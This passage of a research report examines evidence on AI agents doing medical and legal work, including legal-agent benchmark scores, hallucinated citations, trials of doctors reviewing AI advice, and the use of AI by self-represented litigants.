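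Much of the evidence also comes from one hospital. MIRA's cases, the 76 emergency records and AMIE's patients all came from Beth Israel Deaconess, a leading teaching hospital in a wealthy city. Its notes may be fuller than those of a rural clinic, and its patients differ from the people without a regular doctor whom Utah hopes to help. Microsoft also plans to test MAI-DxO there. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. Independent assessments avoid the main flaw in AMIE's accuracy figures. But because the study as described only compares assessments, it would not show whether patients do better when the AI's decisions take effect.

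Answering that would take a trial that randomly assigns patients either to a doctor or to an agent that diagnoses and treats them and refers the cases it can't handle. A third group could see doctors who use AI, since Emanuel and his coauthors claim that AI alone would outperform them too. Doctors could monitor the agent's decisions, as they did with AMIE, and intervene only under written rules for preventing serious harm. The researchers would have to count each intervention as a failure of the agent, or it would look safer than it is. They would follow every patient, including those who never came back, for at least a month and count deaths, emergency admissions and any serious illnesses that the first assessment missed.

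Such a trial would have to be large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose a missed diagnosis seriously harms 1% of the patients who see a doctor, and a health system would accept the agent only if the trial could rule out a rate above 1.5%. If the agent is as safe as the doctors, the trial would need about 6,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that higher rate. A trial of one narrow task with milder risks could use a wider margin and far fewer patients.

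## How well AI agents complete legal work without help

Researchers test legal agents against lists of what good work must contain, because legal work has no equivalent of a recorded diagnosis to check against. On the most ambitious of these tests, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), the leading model meets more than 96% of the individual requirements but meets all of them in only about a quarter of tasks. How close such an agent is to working alone depends on which requirements it misses.

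### How Harvey's test works

The task about the $458 million purchase of a software company is one of 1,250 that Grupen and colleagues published in May 2026. The tasks cover 24 practice areas and have more than 75,000 marking criteria, or about 60 per task. Mercor, a company that works with Harvey on the test, reports on its *Harvey LAB* leaderboard that the public set has since grown to 1,749 tasks and over 100,000 criteria. Practising lawyers split real client matters into the jobs a partner would give a junior lawyer, then wrote criteria based on what a partner or client would check.

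The instructions average about fifty words. The agent has six tools for running commands and handling files, plus ready-made routines for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In the software company task, 57 criteria cover nine legal issues that the designers planted in the client's documents. One criterion requires the agent to state in its memorandum that a licence stops being exclusive when control of the company changes. Others require it to calculate the client's total financial exposure and to reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

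In the version that Vals AI runs, two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each mark every criterion as pass or fail. The criteria pass rate is the share of criteria that the work meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. The headline score is the average of the two models' all-pass rates.

The news site LawNext points out that Harvey, which sells legal AI, decided with its research partners what counts as good legal work. A hard test benefits Harvey because low scores for general models give firms a reason to buy a product built around those models. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks and criteria, which limits the problem, but Vals AI scores models on 120 private tasks.

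### From 7% to 27% in six months

The first results were poor. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, late May 2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first with an all-pass rate of 7.1%. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with 27.08%, or about 32 of the 120 tasks. With so few tasks, that score could vary by about eight points either way by chance, which could also explain its small lead over two models at 25%.

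The two figures come from different versions of the test, which Vals AI warns against comparing. Some of the rise comes from changes that made the test fairer. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also stopped failing agents that ran out of room for text, and it now prompts agents that stop without declaring their work finished.

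Better models account for much of the rest. On a Mercor leaderboard that includes both older and newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 8.7% of tasks and the later Opus 5 completed 17.8%. The highest score Mercor reports is 27.4%. Prices have also fallen. In May, the leading model cost about $51 per task. In November, Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task, and Muse Ember, one of the models that scored 25%, cost 12 cents and took six minutes.

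The software around a model also affects its results. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) added checklists and automatic checks of dates, figures and sources to several agents. With GPT-5.5, the all-pass rate rose from 3.8% to 11.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the memoranda met more of the criteria on average, up from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the all-pass rate barely changed, from 11.8% to 12.0%.

### Why 96% of the criteria becomes 27% of the tasks

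Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would meet every criterion in a 60-criterion task about 10% of the time (0.963⁶⁰). It actually met every criterion in 27% of tasks, which means that its errors cluster in fewer tasks.

Errors might cluster because some tasks are harder, or just because some have longer lists of criteria. Suppose half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100. The average would still be 60, but if errors were independent, the agent would pass every criterion on 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or about 25% of all tasks. Length does matter in legal research. In a separate test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents fully answered 41.8% of questions with six criteria or fewer, but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more.

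How a law firm could use the agent depends on why its errors cluster. If they cluster in recognisable kinds of work, the firm can keep that work for its lawyers and delegate the rest. The firm can safely delegate only small jobs if errors cluster in tasks with more to get right. Harvey's private set has about five tasks per practice area, too few to show which areas are safe to delegate.

If errors were independent, an agent would need to meet about 99.9% of criteria to pass every criterion on 95% of tasks. That is fewer than one error per 1,000 criteria, compared with 37 for Gemini 4 Argon, the leading agent. The target is slightly easier because errors cluster in the same tasks. Argon misses an average of about three criteria on each task it fails, and if future failures followed that pattern, meeting 99.75% of criteria would be enough. An agent would still have to make only about one-fifteenth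 as many errors as Argon does.

Marking errors could keep even perfect work from reaching 95%. If the markers wrongly failed just 1% of criteria, a flawless memorandum with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues compared AI markers with three attorneys on 341 criteria from their research test. The AI marker they chose matched the attorneys' majority view on 87.4% of criteria, while agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%. The AI was no worse a marker than a lawyer, but neither was accurate enough to certify work that needs 60 correct verdicts.

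The leaderboards also rank only AI models, so they don't show how a junior lawyer would score on the same tasks. Harvey could find out by giving a few dozen of its private tasks to junior lawyers, with a normal amount of time, and having the same markers grade their work without knowing who wrote it. Until then, 27% is evidence that agents often produce incomplete work, but not that they produce worse work than the people they would replace.

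### What a failed task would mean for the client

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass marking by arguing that a report finding eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because the missing ones could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes. This is a good reason to check the report before sending it to the client. But under all-pass marking, a report also fails if it finds all ten risks and leaves out one severity rating.

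Neither the all-pass rate nor the criteria pass rate shows how serious an agent's mistakes are. Two memoranda on the software company could each meet 54 of the 57 criteria and so score the same on both measures. One might have a missing rating, a wrong subtotal and a misquoted date, which a partner could correct in minutes. The other might fail three criteria because the agent never opened the contract that lets the company's largest customer leave after the sale.

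Harvey's results do not separate serious failures from trivial ones. Geng and Liu come closest to doing so by sorting the failed criteria by cause. For GPT-5.5 without their additions, 23% of failures were missing facts, 16% were wrong or missing numbers and dates, and 10% were misused legal rules. Only 8% concerned the document's format, so agents are unlikely to fail mainly on presentation. However, the cause of an error doesn't show how much harm it would do, since a wrong date could be the deadline for a claim or the date of a covering letter.

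The research test is more informative because each criterion is worth one to three points, with three for the central legal conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues report that about 41% of failed answers, or 29.5% of all answers across the 13 models, missed at least one three-point criterion. The other failures were not all harmless, because the one- and two-point criteria often covered a required statute or precedent.

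An agent can meet every criterion and still write something false, because the criteria mostly list what the work must include. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, from the company Artificial Analysis, therefore checks each document against the client's file and gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on an important point. On that test, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% and averaged 0.03, or about one for every 33 tasks.

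Astra for Law led that board with a score of 20.8%, while Muse Spark 1.3 scored 8.9%. A firm that chose by criteria pass rate would have picked the agent that misstated the client's documents more than fifty times as often. When nobody will review the work, the rate of material falsehoods probably matters more than the pass rate, because a reader may notice a gap in a memorandum but has little reason to doubt a confident statement about a contract.

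### Finding the law

*Legal Research Bench* tests whether an agent can find the law, whereas Harvey's test mainly requires it to master a client's file. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. The agent can search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours. Its answer counts as correct only if it meets all of the roughly nine criteria and its links lead to the authorities it names.

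In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulier stops paying. Under Virginia's rules for this kind of lease, the haulier must keep paying the finance company, which is not responsible for the defects. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met all 12, but failed because it cited no authority, so a client would have had no way of knowing that its advice was sound.

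Opus 4.8 had the best score in the original study, with 42.9% of answers fully correct. By 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 43.8% on that leaderboard, close to its earlier result, so the higher top score comes from better models, not an easier test.

The agents depend heavily on what they can look up. Without search tools, Opus 4.8 answered 8.7% of questions correctly. An agent that cannot reach a paid database or an unreported decision may therefore do much worse than these scores suggest. More searching did not by itself improve accuracy. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% right, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls.

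Agents had most trouble reconciling legal authorities, for example when courts disagree or two sets of rules apply at once. They fully answered 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on them. Results also varied by area of law. On the November leaderboard, models averaged 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law, where even the best model answered only ten of the 22 questions correctly.

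### Comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers would not necessarily do better than AI agents that score low under strict marking. In *VLAIR* (October 2025), Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and a group of lawyers using traditional research methods. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products scored within four points of one another. One of the products, Alexi, answered 80% of the questions accurately, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to Alexi's press release on Business Wire.

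This is the best direct evidence for AI alone in law, and the models have improved since. But it covers only self-contained questions, which are the easiest part of a lawyer's work to hand over. The study also included none of the market leaders, according to Legal Technology's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LexisNexis withdrew its product from an earlier comparison on seven document tasks, including marking up contracts and building chronologies, according to Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*. When vendors can withdraw, the published results may make the industry's products look better than they are.

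The missing vendors make it harder to choose a product, but they hardly weaken the comparison with lawyers, because ChatGPT, which anyone could use, performed about as well as the specialist tools. The lack of lawyers in the later, stricter test is a more serious gap. Vals AI could fix this by asking attorneys who had not seen the questions to answer a sample of them with the same three-hour limit. The result would show whether 56% is below, at or above the profession's normal standard.

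### Wrong and invented citations

The best-known figures on citations are out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that general chatbots of the time hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested specialist research tools in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33%. Both ranges include false statements about the law as well as invented cases.

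LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the older results because vendors have since changed their products. It also notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from Westlaw's owner. One brief shows that errors still occur, but not how often.

In *Legal Research Bench*, current agents passed outright in 27.2% of runs. In another 4.3%, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of its sources. Roughly one in seven otherwise complete answers therefore had a source problem. Invented cases are probably less common than that, because a dead link, a link to the wrong page or a missing citation also counts as a failure.

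A citation can be wrong even if its link works. Thomson Reuters (2026) warns that an answer can cite a real authority that doesn't support the point attached to it, and that simple pass-or-fail marking can hide this. The warning is sound, although it suits the company, which sells research tools. Testers can only find a misused authority by reading the judgment, so they would need to have lawyers read a random sample of the passages that agents cite and record how many support the claim.

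### Deciding a case and running one

Some researchers have asked AI to decide disputes as a judge would. Adam Unikowsky tried this informally with Supreme Court briefs. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago ran a controlled experiment, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the human judges.

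In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants AI to apply a clear rule consistently, such as a time limit for suing over a debt. They are harder to interpret where the law leaves room for judgment. A judge moved by sympathy may be making a mistake or using discretion that the law deliberately gives. Following rules more accurately does not help decide a case where the parties disagree about which of two fair outcomes is better.

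In all three tests, people had already done most of the work of a case. They had established the facts, chosen the issues, found the precedents and written out the arguments. A model that decides a case well from the finished papers may still be unable to prepare them. In the plumber's claim for £3,000, the legal rule is simply that a customer who orders work must pay for it. But someone still has to find out whether the director or the company placed the order, whether a text message changed the price, and whether the debtor has any money. If the debtor replies that a pipe leaked, the plumber needs photographs, a witness and perhaps a new offer.

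Unlike a disease, an opponent in a legal case can react strategically to what the agent does, which makes the work harder. A defendant can hold back a document, raise a new defence or make an offer that expires within days. The folders in Harvey's test stay the same whatever the agent does, so the test can't measure how well it copes with an opponent.

### Which parts of a case have evidence

**Gathering facts.** Agents do well at finding facts in a closed folder. A newer part of Harvey's benchmark is closer to office life. *Recursa* (2026) describes its 250 tasks, set in a simulated law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 files, where a simple keyword search will not find everything. But the facts are still on file, whereas a real client may not mention an important text message unless somebody asks. In medicine, Google tested this kind of fact-gathering by having its AMIE system interview real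 patients. In law, actors could play clients who reveal certain facts only when asked a suitable question, and researchers could count how many of these facts agents and solicitors obtain.

Legal research is the best-measured part of legal work, with expert questions, strict marking and a comparison with lawyers. The tests cover only US law in English, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents would do an English solicitor's work or handle the law of countries whose cases are harder to find online.

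**Drafting.** Harvey's tasks include memoranda, marked-up contracts and court filings, and the agents do well on most criteria. These criteria reflect what a friendly partner would check, but the quality of a contract depends more on how well it holds up against a hostile reader. Researchers could test this by paying experienced litigators to look for loopholes in a mix of contracts written by agents and by lawyers, without telling them who wrote which.

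**Negotiation.** Drozdov and colleagues left out negotiation, strategy and advising clients because these have no single correct answer, but they can still be scored by results. Suppose the plumber would secretly accept £2,400 and the debtor would secretly pay up to £2,700. Any settlement between those sums is better for both than a trial. An agent that insists on £2,800 loses the deal, and one that reveals the plumber's minimum could get the plumber up to £300 less. Researchers could have agents and solicitors each negotiate many such disputes against the same human opponents, and record the sum obtained, the deals lost, any confidential information revealed and any lie told, since a lawyer may not deceive the other side.

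**Hearings.** Neither benchmark includes an oral hearing, and a barrister argued the Garfield client's case. An advocate has to answer unexpected questions, concede a weak point at the right moment and notice when a witness changes their story. Retired judges could hold mock hearings by text, without knowing whether a person or an agent was replying. This would test reasoning but not the ability to read a witness's face, so cross-examination would need a separate test by video.

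Testing each part of the work separately would not show how well an agent moves from one part to the next, but a full simulation would test both. Actors would bring small claims to either an agent or a solicitor, and a practising lawyer would defend every claim. A retired judge would then decide each claim without knowing which side had used AI. If solicitors won 60% of the claims and agents won 75%, about 150 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also count claims that the agent wrongly advised the client to drop, because those would never reach the judge.

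## Whether human review makes the result better or worse

Most of the services described so far rely on a professional to check the AI's work, and the JAMA essay predicts that this checking will do harm. If *e* is again the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, the error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

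Suppose an AI errs in 8% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, which leaves 4%. If the reviewer also changes 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, that adds 4.6 percentage points, and review raises the error rate from 8% to 8.6%. If the reviewer changes only 2% of them, the rate falls to 5.8%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the reviewer makes about 4.3% of the right answers wrong. Few reviewers would know from experience whether they were above or below that figure.

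### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date. It gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the doctors' scores, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Doctors who had access to it may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

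The same team's *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, and in this study GPT-4 helped them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* discusses these results alongside a trial by McDuff and colleagues, who gave 20 doctors difficult published cases and a Google model.

Two later trials changed how the doctor and the AI worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the cases from the diagnosis trial and scored them the same way. Their version of GPT-4 gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and commented on the differences. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them an AI's answer to each question, with its sources,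 and let them change their minds.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% (90% in the paper's summary) |
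| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. AI alone had the highest score in every row, though its lead on management was negligible and its lead in the Everett trial was not statistically significant. A better way for doctors and AI to work together seems to close most of the gap in the first trial between doctors using AI and AI alone.

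The dermatology trial is the most useful for the formula because it recorded each doctor's answer before and after they saw the AI's. Seeing the AI's answer led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, a large gain over doctors working alone. The published counts also let us treat the doctor as the AI's reviewer. The AI was right in 644 of 736 cases. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases it got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's. Overall, *c* was about 34%, *s* was about 10%, and review reduced the number of right answers from 644 to 608.

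These were exam questions with no patient to examine, so the doctors could not add observations of their own. On the other hand, the AI was Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best model available, and a stronger one would have left the doctors fewer errors to catch.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a randomised study from April 2026 that tested a newer model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors with GPT-5.4 did better than doctors without AI, but worse than many AI systems alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its sound suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

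The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had not mentioned, and the combination lost points mainly because they left out the AI's good advice. This suggests letting reviewers add to an AI's plan freely but asking them for a reason before they remove anything. Free additions would help with omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. But the rule might make plans too long, and nobody has yet tried it on patients.

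Research outside medicine has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, pooled 370 results, mostly from AI that predates chatbots. The same group's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has 1,955 results. In the update, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. The 2024 gap was 0.23 standard deviations.

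That is a demanding standard, because the better performer is identified only after the fact, and it was sometimes the person. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. But after so many experiments, it is hard to argue that adding a person to a good AI is safe by default.

### When the AI is wrong

Reviewers are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, so researchers test them by planting errors in its answers. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained serious planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free ones, so the course did not fully protect them from automation bias. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites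 an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the AI showed visually how it had reached its answer.

An AI's sources can make reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes. Chanda and colleagues looked at 48 cases in which the doctor started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one. Doctors who thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and harder questions may have both made the doctors less confident and produced more plausible sources. Still, companies add citations so that professionals can check the AI, and these doctors often seem to have relied on the citations instead of checking.

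Warnings seem more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

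Reviewers apparently catch more errors when something tells them where to look. The effect could fade in practice, because real errors would be far rarer than one in two and a doctor who has seen fifty cases without a warning may stop reading. If other models can find the errors, a hospital could send only the flagged cases to a doctor, which would be an argument for escalation over having someone approve everything.

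The reviewer's experience also matters. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. A hospital short of specialists might be tempted to have junior doctors approve the AI's decisions, but the doctors who gain the most from its advice may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

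### Clinics where AI checks the clinician

The best evidence for keeping people involved comes from working clinics. Penda Health, a chain in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must open a red one before going on. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

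*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI system. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the system used.

The randomised trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA essay, run at the same chain, supports a more cautious conclusion. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the system cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range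 ran from a 45% cut to an 8% rise.

Clinicians in the trial often failed to act on all of the AI's good advice, even when the software forced them to read it. An expert panel read 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716.

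*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured how well health workers at two clinics in Nigeria filtered an AI's advice. The workers, who had three years' training, wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving the AI's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient independently. The workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

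Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This casts some doubt on the Penda error rates, which also came from reading records, because an AI can improve the notes without improving the care.

The clinic studies support giving AI to clinicians who are going to decide anyway. In all of them the AI checked the human, so they do not test the JAMA essay's claim about human review. The written tests also leave out the physical examination, which a person had to do in Njeri's case after the software prompted her to listen to the boy's heart.

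### What happens to the reviewer's skill

A colonoscopy study is the main evidence that doctors lose skill when they work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

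If reviewers do lose skill, *c* falls. In the example with an 8% error rate and a reviewer who changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones, review stops helping once the reviewer catches fewer than 23% of the errors. The original 50% is well above that threshold, but a health system would have to measure *c* regularly to know how close its reviewers were to it.

Penda's clinicians seemed to learn during the study, as the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have differed from the endoscopists because they made a decision and then received a correction, as a trainee does, whereas the endoscopists had AI pointing out growths while they looked. If so, the timing of the AI's input affects reviewers' future skill as well as the current decision.

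### Law students with AI

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz, compared law students' exam results with and without help from GPT-4. The help raised marks on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The weakest students improved a great deal, while the best did worse. With carefully written prompts, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average student using it.

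Schwarcz and other colleagues then ran a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and saved time on most tasks. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students with no AI, but those who used o1-preview handed in more. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the students made the AI's drafts better or worse. Students also know less than the solicitor who would normally review such work.

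### Invented cases over a lawyer's signature

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving material that AI invented. It had 2,149 entries in October 2026, according to figures quoted by Legal Futures, and a separate British tracker kept by Matthew Lee had 81. Lawyers did not sign all of the filings in Charlotin's database, because some people were representing themselves. Specialist research tools do not always prevent such errors, as the CoCounsel brief of April 2026 showed.

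Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed, and an invented case is among the easiest errors to find. The duty failed because it assigns blame for errors without ensuring that anyone checks for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made AI-invented citations famous in 2023, the lawyer who signed the papers had not read the decisions they cited. He relied on a colleague, who had got them from ChatGPT and had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real.

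In the formula, *c* is the share of documents that someone checks multiplied by the share of errors they find in those documents. A lawyer who checks 60% of filings and spots 95% of the invented cases in them catches 57% of all invented cases. Harsher penalties might make lawyers check more often, but a lawyer whose last hundred checks found nothing has little reason to expect the next one to find anything. People also tend to trust a reference that looks precise, as the dermatologists did. Software that looks up every reference before filing would solve most of this problem, because it would keep checking even after a long run without errors.

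The database is weak evidence on whether review makes legal work better overall. It counts failures of review but not the invented cases that lawyers caught or the filings in which they used AI. It also omits work that cites real cases but reaches the wrong conclusion, as Patron notes in Legal Futures.

### Who should see the answer first

Everett and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after writing down their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

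Forming a view first protects the reviewer from the AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to defend a mistake of their own, as with the 61 wrong answers in the dermatology trial. Forming a view first is therefore most useful when the reviewer is about as good as the AI. When the AI is much better, the reviewer's first opinion is more often the one that needs correcting. Everett's team also saw signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, so software should withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

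A third possibility is an auditor, who doesn't decide the case and only checks for a short list of faults, such as an overlooked allergy, a missing blood test or a citation to a case that doesn't exist. In theory this is the best arrangement for a very accurate AI, because the auditor has few chances to make a right answer wrong, but none of the trials above tested it. The Nigerian study gives one reason for caution. Its academic reviewers, who read only the notes, approved of changes that the doctors who had met the patients thought had little value.

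### A trial of review itself

A trial could compare these arrangements by randomly assigning cases to four groups. In the first, the AI's answer would stand. In the second, a doctor would approve or change it. In the third, a doctor would record their own view before seeing it. In the fourth, a doctor could block it only for a listed fault, and would then pass the case to a colleague. The trial should use a current model and the errors it makes naturally. It should also give reviewers a normal workload, because a doctor with forty cases to approve will read less carefully than a volunteer with six. Other doctors would determine the right answer from later tests and follow-up, without relying on the notes. Researchers would report *c* and *s* for each arrangement, both overall and for dangerous errors alone.

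The trial would not need to be very large, because the AI's original answer is on file and researchers can compare it with the reviewed answer in each case. If review cut errors from 8% to 5.8%, as in the earlier example, a trial of about 1,000 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more cases if reviewers differed greatly from one another. Choosing between two forms of review would require a larger trial, with more than 9,000 cases in each group to distinguish an error rate of 5.8% from one of 6.8%.

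Law firms could test human review on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a claim is out of time. Solicitors would review AI-drafted advice in the time they normally spend on a trainee's note. The drafts should include both invented cases and real cases that the AI has misapplied, and one group of drafts should be checked only by software that verifies the references. If the solicitors did no better than the software, paying them to review the drafts would add only their formal approval.

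## Patients and litigants who use AI with no professional involved

Professional review of AI output cannot help people who have no doctor or lawyer, such as the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care doctor. Ebron (2026) reports in *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* that nearly 80% of people in US civil courts represent themselves. Ebron's company serves these people, but Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that speakers at a Stanford conference gave a similar figure, three-quarters. Some of these people could have afforded a lawyer, so the figures are not an exact measure of unmet need.

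Many people already use AI instead of consulting a professional. About 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures cited in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

### The argument from access

For someone with no doctor or lawyer, AI only has to be better than a web search, a friend's guess or doing nothing. A person who ignores a lawsuit usually loses it, however good their defence would have been. A litigant named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. On this view, a regulator who compares a chatbot with a good solicitor is using the wrong standard, because most of the chatbot's users would never have hired one.

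Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, put the argument into a simple model. A person with a claim worth *v* has three options. They can pay a lawyer *p*, who wins with probability *L*. They can run the case themselves, at a cost of *d* in time and effort, and win with a lower probability *S*. Or they can give up. If AI removes a share *a* of the effort, the expected gains are:

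- hiring a lawyer: *L* × *v* − *p*
- self-representation: *S* × *v* − (1 − *a*) × *d*
- giving up: 0

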